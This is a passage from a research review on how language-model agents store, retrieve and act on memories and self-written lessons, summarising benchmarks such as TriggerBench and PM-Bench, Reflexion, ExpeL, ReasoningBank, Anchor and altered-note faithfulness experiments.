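If a model has to decide when to search its memory, it may never search when it doesn't suspect it has a relevant note. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), agents using advanced memory systems searched their memory at least once in only 57.3% of sessions on average. One system, Hermes, completed 26.3% of tool-using sessions when the harness ran searches at fixed points, but 10.4% when the agent had to decide when to search.

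*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a coding agent never called its memory tools in 114 turns. The tools worked, the agent had four notes relevant to its task, and its instruction files repeatedly told it to use the tools. This was a single run, and the study does not show that ignoring the notes harmed the code, because all 12 graded runs passed their tests.

### Remembering to act when a cue appears

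Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment, such as passing on a message when a colleague arrives. An agent with a lesson from an earlier session faces a similar problem, since it has to recognise when the lesson applies.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,265 tasks. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and, after talking about other things, says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. The researchers also asked direct questions about the same dialogues, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these correctly, even when the dialogue was 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90%, when it saw only the two relevant exchanges, to under 40% at that length. The information was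 in the context throughout, so these were failures to use it.

In tasks like the cello one, GPT-4.1 acted in 57% of cases when the user only stated the fact, and in all cases when the user also asked for a warning. The request did not reveal what the later cue would be. With 40,000 tokens of context, adding the request raised the rate from 32% to 81%. A note that asks for action may therefore work better than one that only records a fact, though the experiment tested users' messages, not an agent's own notes.

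Models can also miss an instruction when they have other work to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, such as ending with a set phrase. They followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time, but only 67% to 72% when the same prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. Compliance was 93% to 100% when the rule was in a prominent position and a reminder came at the end, but those prompts also left out the writing task, so the reminder may not explain all of the improvement.

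*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) puts agents through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any delayed task is due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source. GPT-5.4's best F1 score was 79.1. When the cue was hidden in a source other than the clock, agents carried out an average of at most 16.7% of the tasks in any set-up.

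When the harness prompted the agents more often, every 30 simulated minutes, to consider checking these sources, wrong actions across eight models rose from 199 to 489 and average F1 fell from 60.0 to 57.8. Average F1 rose to 65.1 when the agents could choose whether to receive the prompts.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate list of things still to be done, each with the condition for doing it, if known. A model compares new events with the list and removes a one-off item once the agent has acted on it. On PM-Bench, this method raised the share of due actions carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 43% to 70% and cut the false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 10%.

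In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model monitors the agent, keeps notes on requirements and failed attempts, and decides at regular intervals whether to interrupt with a reminder. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gains were only about 2.5 points, so some of Sonnet's improvement may have come from a stronger model's help. The reminders concerned events within a single task, not lessons from earlier sessions.

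### What a memory test has to include

Asking an agent about a fact tests whether the agent stored the fact and can find it when the question names it. Users would naturally check this way too, and a correct answer may give them false confidence that the agent will act on the fact. To test whether it will, a developer needs to make a request that depends on the fact without mentioning it.

The test also needs cases in which the agent should stay silent. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user has already dealt with the risk before the cue appears. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave 98% of the reminders it should have given in the basic tasks, but responded correctly in only 44% of these resolved cases. Compared with giving GPT-4.1 the whole dialogue, using a simplified version of Letta, a memory system that always keeps key facts in the model's context, raised correct reminders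 from 55% to 65% but lowered accuracy on the resolved cases from 77% to 55%. InMind has no such cases, so an agent could improve its score there by warning about everything.

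## Experiments with lessons that agents write for themselves

In most of the tests so far, a user or researcher supplied the fact, and the agent only had to find and apply it. An agent that writes its own lessons has to work out the fact itself. The lesson may be wrong, too vague to act on, or sound but unused. A rising score doesn't show which of these is true. It doesn't even show that the lesson helped, because an agent that fails, writes a lesson and then succeeds might have succeeded on the second try without it.

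### How Reflexion works

The best-known method comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness records the trajectory.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. After a failure, a model reads the trajectory and the verdict, and writes a reflection.
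4. The harness resets the task and starts a new attempt with the reflection in the context.

The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The harness usually keeps only the last one to three reflections.

In one published example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its steps and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first. That diagnosis is doubtful, since on the next attempt it again took the mug before using the lamp, and succeeded. But the agent had also recorded in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1.

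With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than when the same agent retried without them. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the gain was 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%.

These gains depended on repeated tries at the same task. The lamp was still on desk 1 the second time, so the agent could reuse a detail that would be useless in another house. The gains also depended on a reliable signal of failure. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try and 68% with tests and reflections. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell which programs already worked, so it broke some of them. On another set of problems, in Python,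 many more wrong programs passed the model's own tests, and the model scored 77% with Reflexion and 80% without it.

Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product matching a description. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

### The dispute over self-correction

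Some of the early gains relied on information that an agent in real use would not have. In the HotPotQA test, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only when it was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that this prevents the agent from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. They had models review their own answers with and without that protection, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

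| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Review, stopping once the answer is correct | Two rounds of review, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the signal, every score fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. On the multiple-choice questions, asking it to look for problems seems to have made it more likely to switch to another plausible option.

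This finding means that a lesson is doubtful if the only evidence for it is the model's own opinion that it made a mistake. It agrees with the Rust result, where reflection without tests did harm. It does not refute Reflexion where a test or an error message provides the feedback.

Better models have not clearly removed the problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A second pass raised its accuracy by 0.6% on one objective task and lowered it by 3.0% on another, while human annotators gained 6.0% and 4.7% on average. On the first task, the model was already right 94.8% of the time, so it had little left to correct. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The change since 2023 is clearer for agents that get an outside signal.

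### Reflection compared with simply trying again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed without any lesson. To measure what the lesson adds, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same first attempt. If it failed, one copy of the agent wrote a reflection before trying again and another tried again without one, with up to six attempts each. The tests used WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages.

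| Solved within six attempts (%) | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50.0 | 46.0 |

GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain is well beyond chance (95% interval, 8 to 25 points), and it came on the benchmark where Reflexion failed in 2023. But reflection lowered both of GLM-4.7-FlashX's scores, so the method's value depends on the model.

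A further experiment separated writing a reflection from reading it. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini wrote reflections after its failures, and the harness showed them before every new attempt, before some attempts chosen at random, or never. On HotPotQA, the agent ended with 49% of questions correct when it always saw its reflections and 50% when it never did. Without seeing them, it retried the 64 questions it had first got wrong and recovered 14. Shinn and colleagues had reported that their agents recovered none without reflections.

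On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness withheld them a quarter of the time. The first two scores are close, but the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 others only with plain retry. A reflection commits the next attempt to one explanation of the failure. This saves time if the explanation is right, but if it is wrong, the agent may miss an alternative that a fresh attempt would have found.

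As a remedy, Bai and colleagues had a model list several possible approaches after each failure and divide its remaining attempts among them. After failing to buy a foundation, for example, the model allotted three attempts to trying a different product, two to rechecking the options of the same product, and none to repeating the purchase unchanged. This method beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though both gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

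Writing and reading reflections takes extra text, so methods given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) therefore compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens on maths problems, without showing any method the correct answer. In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat answering the question several times and taking the most common answer. On the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, methods that rewrite answers scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than this baseline. These included a version of Reflexion forced to reflect every time. On the smallest model, ordinary Reflexion never reflected, because the model judged all its answers correct.

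*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) attributes the problem in small code-writing models to seeing their own failed program, which they tend to reproduce almost unchanged. Reflection weakened this tendency but did not remove it. At 1.5 billion parameters, reflection scored 6.1 points lower than blind retries. At 7 billion, it only matched them, while using 2.5 times as much output. These results on small models don't show what a frontier agent would do.

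*DecompGym* (2026) tests newer models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on designing algorithms for optimisation problems. A judge explains why an attempt failed, and the reflecting agent reads the explanation. Of the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94 and one fresh attempt solved 67. After ten attempts, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 cases to seven. Reflection helped most when the judge named the defect, such as an unproven claim that a solution was the best possible, and less when the judge said only that the result missed its target. The fresh attempts started from the original task without the judge's explanation, so part of the advantage may come from the feedback rather than the reflection.

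### Turning trajectories into lessons for new tasks

A Reflexion note is about one task, and the agent needs it for only a few more attempts. Lessons for new tasks have to leave out details specific to the old one, such as the desk number, and keep what applies to other tasks. Three widely used systems do this in different ways.

ExpeL, published by Zhao, Huang and colleagues in 2024, starts with a training phase in which the agent tries a set of tasks, often several times. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns across successes on different tasks. It keeps its conclusions as a list of rules, and can add, edit, upvote or downvote them. On a new task, the agent receives both these condensed lessons and the raw trajectories of successful attempts at similar tasks.

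Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Suzgun and colleagues, has no training phase. The model answers each question while a single document of strategies and useful code is in its context. A second model call, the curator, then reads the answer and writes a new version of the document, with no feedback on whether the answer was correct. The new version replaces the old one, so anything the curator leaves out is lost.

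ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues, stores lessons as separate entries. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and extracts a few strategies from it, or warnings if it failed. Each entry has a title, a short description and the advice itself. An embedding search picks entries for later tasks. New entries don't overwrite old ones, but the search can miss relevant entries.

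Lessons that agents write for themselves can help with tasks they have not seen. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for producing such lessons, ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*. On new ALFWorld tasks, the model succeeded 61% of the time without memory, 83% with ExpeL and 80% with ReasoningBank. On WebShop, its average score rose from 46 without memory to 55 with ExpeL and 63 with ReasoningBank.

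Dynamic Cheatsheet has done less well in such environments. When Bai and colleagues adapted it to repeated attempts at one task, it beat plain retry in only two of six settings. ACE, a related system that only adds to its playbook, beat plain retry in five. Neither system was designed for this use, but whether a system replaces its document or adds to it also matters over longer periods.

### How repeated rewriting harms useful lessons

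*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as a model keeps consolidating its lessons. In its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the agent has to write a program that turns each input grid into its output. Every puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring them. Because the researchers know which rule and change produced each puzzle, they can see when a model merges lessons that don't belong together. They can also supply correct solutions, which rules out faulty experience as the cause of bad lessons.

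The agent has one store for episodes, meaning puzzles with their solutions, and another for condensed lessons. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Force:** the model must consolidate in every round, and no episode survives to the next.
- **Auto:** the model chooses whether to keep an episode, delete it or consolidate it.
- **Episodes only:** the model can keep or delete episodes but cannot write lessons.

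In one experiment, GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. It saw the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. Over ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 56%, compared with 70% when the model consolidated the puzzles together.

The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the loss, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model happened to solve. On a wider and fairer set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles cannot explain the drop between the first pass and the tenth.

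Rewriting often helps before it harms. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked at around 20 updates and then declined. On WebShop, lessons drawn from 8 examples gave a success rate of 0.64, but lessons from 128 examples gave 0.20, the same as no memory. Stronger models that managed their own memory files on ARC-AGI Stream followed a similar course:

| Accuracy (%) | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
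|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Each figure is based on 50 puzzles, and the highest of many measurements will be partly luck, so the peaks are probably too high. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher at the end than at the start, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished ten points lower than with no memory.

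A long context does not explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. To find the cause, they gave GPT-5.4 one puzzle at a time and restricted what each update could do:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
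| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Editing lessons did the most damage, while deleting them helped. Seeing old lessons also distorted the new ones the model wrote. Even without either problem, the model lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson. Hiding old lessons isn't a practical remedy, though. When each update covered eight puzzles, hiding them didn't help, and the model wrote so many duplicates that they no longer fit in its context.

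The benefit of whole episodes is clearer than the benefit of letting the agent choose. Zhang and colleagues report that Auto agents were twice as accurate as Force agents. In their ten-run repeats, though, Auto was ahead only when updates came one puzzle at a time, by 49.0% to 43.2%. Force was ahead with 8 or 32 puzzles per update. But when the researchers let Auto agents read only one of their two stores, agents reading episodes kept nearly all the benefit, while agents reading lessons did no better than those with no memory. Using episodes only also worked as well as Auto or better.

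Episodes have this advantage because the agent can decide which details matter when it sees the new puzzle. A model that must consolidate immediately has to decide before it sees that puzzle, and often before it has seen enough examples to sort them. When consolidation was optional, the model needed 568 examples before its stored episodes covered all six selection rules. Under Force, it had to draw lessons from eight examples at a time and often merged different rules into one.

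The test probably favours episodes. Six rules and seven changes allow only 42 combinations, so in a long stream most new puzzles are likely to resemble an earlier one. Summarised records of single episodes also did better on ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with them and 75% with the best lesson-writing method. Results were mixed on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in everyday apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best there with ACE's lessons, at 74% against 70% for the best set of episodes.

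### Telling wrong, vague and unused lessons apart

The lessons that Zhang and colleagues published show how these faults arise. In one run, they showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Two of the five lessons left at the end explained, in enough detail to follow, how to shift the strokes of "glyph-like objects", but no puzzle had such a rule. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that kept appearing in failed solutions.

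An agent can also apply a lesson that was right for one task to another where it is wrong. In another run, the memory shrank to a single lesson about keeping and hollowing out objects inside a frame. GPT-5.4 then met a puzzle that required erasing everything of one colour. Its program passed all ten test grids when it had no memory, but with the lesson it wrote a program that looked for a frame and passed none. Telling GPT-5.4 to treat lessons as tentative hints raised its accuracy with the damaged memory from 48% to 66%, so some of the harm came from relying on the lessons too much.

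A lesson can be true but vague. GPT-5 mini rewrote its lesson about a single puzzle, "recolour the largest object", 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size". By the last version, the instruction was to find "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute. Reflections written in the middle of a task can be even less informative. In a small pilot in *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen model regularly reported on a checklist that it had found no contradictions and was on track. In only one of 60 problems did it change course because of a reflection, and it went from one wrong answer to another.

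A sound lesson that goes unused is harder to identify. Comparing the agent's actions with and without the lesson shows whether the lesson had any effect, but if the actions are the same, the agent may have ignored the lesson or may already have known what to do. Altered-note experiments extend this comparison by changing what the lesson says. Yin and colleagues made the with-and-without comparison for 2,785 lessons that an agent had drawn from ALFWorld, and found that most barely changed which type of action the agent preferred.

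### Testing a lesson at the decision it came from

Yin and colleagues turned this comparison into a test that a lesson must pass before the harness stores it. In their system, Anchor, a model reads a finished trajectory and selects up to five decisions that mattered. It labels each as one to repeat or correct and writes a short hint for it. The harness then restores the exact context of each decision and has the model score the available actions with and without the hint, without carrying any of them out.

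The first check is whether the hint makes a difference. If P and P′ are the probabilities of the actions without and with the hint, Anchor computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

M = H((P + P′)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(P′)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. M is 0 if the hint changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no action in common. A hint to repeat a good action needs at least 0.05 bits, and one to correct a mistake needs 0.12.

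The second check is whether the change is in the right direction. A hint to repeat an action must raise that action's probability by at least 0.04 and leave it as the top choice. A correction must either lower the mistaken action's probability by at least 0.10 or make another action the top choice.

In an invented example, an agent chose the wrong one of two options. It gives that option a probability of 80% without the hint and 30% with it. M is about 0.19 bits, so the hint passes both checks. If the hint had instead raised the probability of the wrong option from 30% to 80%, M would be the same, but Anchor would reject the hint.

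The second check made nearly all the difference on 402 new ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-27B:

| Lessons stored | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2 |
| Every candidate | 73.4 |
| Those that changed the probabilities enough | 74.9 |
| Those that also changed them the right way | 96.3 |

Removing lessons that did little raised success by only 1.5 points, which suggests that they were mostly harmless. Lessons that pushed the agent toward wrong actions lowered it far more. Both kinds of hint helped, since success fell to 86.8% without corrections and to 83.8% without hints to repeat good actions.

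Anchor stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept every candidate lesson. The strongest of ten other methods reached 92.5%, 15 tasks behind Anchor. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, Anchor's lead was wider, at 87.1% to 72.6%. On WebShop with the newer model, Anchor scored 73.5, against 62.7 for ReasoningBank, and used about a third fewer tokens, even counting the tokens used for the tests.

The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which some companies don't provide for their models. It also needs a list of possible actions to compare, which a coding agent that can write any command doesn't have. On ALFWorld, the method scores only the first token of each action, so "take apple" and "take mug" get the same score if both begin with the same token.

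More seriously, the model itself identifies which past actions were mistakes. If it labels a good action as a mistake, a hint that steers the agent away from that action will pass both checks. Even a correct test result covers only the original decision, with the hint already in the context. It doesn't show that a search will find the lesson later, or that the lesson will suit a new case. Anchor also merges similar stored lessons without running the admission test on the merged versions.

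## Experiments that alter the notes and watch whether behaviour changes

Altered-note experiments change the content of an agent's notes and keep everything else the same. If the agent relied on the notes, its behaviour should change. Comparing an agent with and without its notes doesn't show whether their content matters, because adding notes also makes the prompt longer and might make the model more careful, whatever advice they contain.

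Suppose an experimenter runs the agent twice on the Git problem on Windows, once with its note to convert the path before giving it to Python and once with an unrelated note in its place. If the agent converts the path only when it has the original note, it used the note. If it converts the path both times, it already knew what to do and the note was redundant. If it never converts the path, the original note was in the context but had no effect, which is a use failure.

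The main study of this kind is *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It introduced the term "experience faithfulness".

### Four memory systems and seven alterations

Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, along with G-Memory, which gives a team of agents a shared memory. Their nine sets of tasks covered factual questions, mathematics, household simulations and websites.

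| System | Raw trajectories | Condensed lessons | Tasks | Model in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Yes | Yes | HotpotQA, ALFWorld, WebShop | GPT-4o |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | Yes | AIME 2024, Game of 24, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o |
| ReasoningBank | No | Yes | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| G-Memory | Yes, of two kinds | Yes | FEVER, ALFWorld | GPT-4o mini |

The version of Dynamic Cheatsheet in this study also shows the model the three most similar past questions, along with the answers it gave, and these count as the raw trajectories. G-Memory has reference trajectories, which people collected in advance, and others that the agents recorded themselves.

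The abstract gives the number of models as 13, but the description of the set-up gives 10. That description lists six closed models and seven versions of the open-weight Qwen3, so 13 is right. The 10 is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the list would have 10 models without the three newest closed ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). No single test used all 13 models.

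The researchers altered trajectories in three ways and lessons in four:

| Notes | Alteration | What the model receives in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Emptied | The heading "Here are some examples:" with nothing after it |
| Trajectories | Shuffled | The original steps in random order, with the verdict on the answer before the first search |
| Trajectories | Irrelevant | Steps from an unrelated task |
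| Lessons | Emptied | The introductory sentence with no lessons after it |
| Lessons | Corrupted | The original lessons with error markers in place of some words |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | General remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Lessons | Filler | Rows of dots, asterisks and other symbols |

They also ran each system with one kind of note removed completely, including its heading.

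### Trajectories mattered more than lessons

In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, success fell substantially on most tasks when the researchers removed the trajectories, emptied them or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Altering or removing the lessons made little difference on nearly all tasks. The main exceptions were GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult science and engineering questions, where trajectories and lessons had similar effects.

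The clearest published figures come from G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B, the largest of the Qwen3 models, on the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld:

| Notes the agents received | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4 | 105 |
| The agents' own trajectories emptied | 71.6 | 96 |
| Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 | 64 |
| Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6 | 104 |

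Replacing the lessons with symbols lowered the number of tasks the agents completed by one, while replacing the reference trajectories lowered it by 41. But the agents didn't write those reference trajectories. Emptying the trajectories they had recorded themselves lowered the number by nine.

The two alterations to trajectories also differ because an irrelevant trajectory can mislead a model that imitates it, while an empty heading gives the model nothing to imitate. In the published example of an irrelevant trajectory, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". A model could do worse after reading this than after reading no example.

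Trajectories also show the agent how to write its commands and when to finish. An agent that loses them may fail because it no longer has an example of a well-formed attempt, even if it had learned nothing from the past tasks. Lessons seldom contain such examples, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL on six Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded more often, but at every size the agents responded much more to changes in the trajectories than to changes in the lessons. Each model had written its own lessons, and larger models should write better ones, so the researchers conclude that poor lessons cannot be the whole explanation. However, a larger model also starts with more knowledge, so even a better lesson may add nothing new.

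The newer closed models gave similar results. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both kinds of note, Gemini 3 Pro with ReasoningBank and GPT-5.2 with G-Memory. These replications extend the finding to stronger models, but they come from the same group and use the same alterations.

### When lessons are the only notes

Trajectories might overshadow lessons when the context contains both. ReasoningBank makes this testable because it stores only lessons. It retrieves three for each new task.

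On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four sites (a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and a map). But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks or rows of symbols left success almost unchanged or slightly higher. The content of the lessons hardly seemed to matter, and the same was largely true for two Qwen3 models.

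Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from the presence of a block of text or from its style. Other experiments have not found such a benefit. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, three models given a passage of everyday sentences instead of a note had success rates 0.7 to 3.4 points lower, differences small enough to be due to chance. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) found that on WebArena itself, a note from a different task on the same website changed success by at most 3 points in either direction.

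Chance may also explain some of the ReasoningBank result. Each site has between 106 and 187 tasks, so a difference of a few points between two runs could easily be noise. A fall on all four sites is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment doesn't show why an agent would do better with meaningless symbols than with nothing.

### Vague and misleading lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes for the weak influence of lessons. One is the quality of the lessons themselves. They examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types:

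- **Distraction:** the lesson draws the agent away from the user's goal.
- **Overreliance:** the agent trusts an assumption in the lesson, such as the layout of a page, and doesn't check the live page.
- **Premature inference:** the agent jumps to a conclusion and skips a check or stops early.

| Share of failures, range across four sites | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
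| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

Distraction was much more common in the Qwen3 models. The percentages could come from as few as 8 to 35 failures per model and site, so the exact shares are uncertain.

In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. One of the agent's lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning, did not open the order, and answered $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened a cancelled order and answered $365.42, including $15 for shipping. The study counts the second answer as correct, but this is doubtful because another of its examples dates the same order to May 2023.

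In another case, the agent searching the shop for Anker chargers typed the name into the search box, apparently without submitting the search, and saw unrelated products. It then followed a lesson about what to do when search results are missing, and told the user the shop had none. When run without lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found the chargers.

In both cases the agent read a lesson and acted on it. This is evidence against the idea that agents generally ignore lessons, and it also shows a weakness in using success rates to measure experience faithfulness. If lessons cause the agent to succeed at ten tasks in a hundred and fail at ten others, replacing them with symbols changes what the agent does in twenty tasks but leaves the success rate unchanged.

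### Integrated gradients and the current task

The second proposed cause lies inside the model. To estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, Zhao and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that traces a model's output back to its input. They divided the prompt into the system's instructions, the lessons, the past trajectories, and the record of the current task so far. Their formula for one attention head, a component that determines how much the model draws on each token, is:

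IG = Aᵀ ⊙ |∂L/∂A|

A is the table of attention weights in that head. L is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given output, so |∂L/∂A| is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each weight. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A token with an attention weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.1. If the gradient is zero, the token scores zero however much attention it receives.

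The score for one part of the prompt is the sum over its tokens i and the output tokens j, divided by the number of tokens n in that part:

IG(part) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ IG[i, j]

Standard integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one, but this formula uses only the gradient at the real input. To save memory, the researchers simplified the calculation further. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) and averaged the lengths of these gradients. They justified this by citing earlier work in which the two measures correlated strongly.

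In Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the lessons scored low in every layer, whether they were unaltered, corrupted or replaced with irrelevant ones. Past trajectories scored moderately. The current trajectory scored highest, and its lead grew in the later layers. Smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model favours its immediate context over stored lessons.

These scores don't prove that a lesson had no effect, partly because the researchers computed them only for the agent's final action. A lesson about where to look for an object might determine the first few steps without affecting the last one. The same group later built ExpWeaver, which lets an agent choose when to consult its notes (*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On ALFWorld, agents using it consulted their notes mostly at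 the first step.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a short but decisive phrase in a long block of advice. And a high score doesn't prove that the agent used a note. When the researchers emptied the lessons, the score for that part of the prompt rose in the early and middle layers, even though that part no longer contained any advice.

### Tasks that the model can do without notes

The third proposed cause is that the model already knows enough to do some tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL on two further sets of questions that require several facts, with 100 questions from each:

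| Questions answered exactly right, of 100 | Unaltered notes | Altered trajectories | Altered lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger model scored slightly higher with every altered version than with the original notes. On MuSiQue, every alteration lowered the larger model's score, while six of the seven raised the smaller model's. With 100 questions, a score of 62% has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, so these differences show no clear effect in either direction. A test this small could also miss a lesson that helps with three or four questions in a hundred.

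The explanation is plausible, because these questions are factual and the model learned many of the answers in training. But the researchers altered only one of the two kinds of note in each test. To show that the model needs neither, they would have had to remove both in the same test.

### Ignored lessons and redundant lessons

The asymmetry shows that changing these lessons rarely changed how often agents succeeded. It is less certain that the agents ignored useful lessons, because many of the lessons may not have been useful. The published ExpeL example advises the agent to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous, and to add context to a search that keeps failing. A capable model is likely to do both without advice, so removing or scrambling the lesson should make no difference, even if the agent reads it carefully. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since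 most of the lessons they tested had little effect, but the few that passed Anchor's checks helped a great deal.

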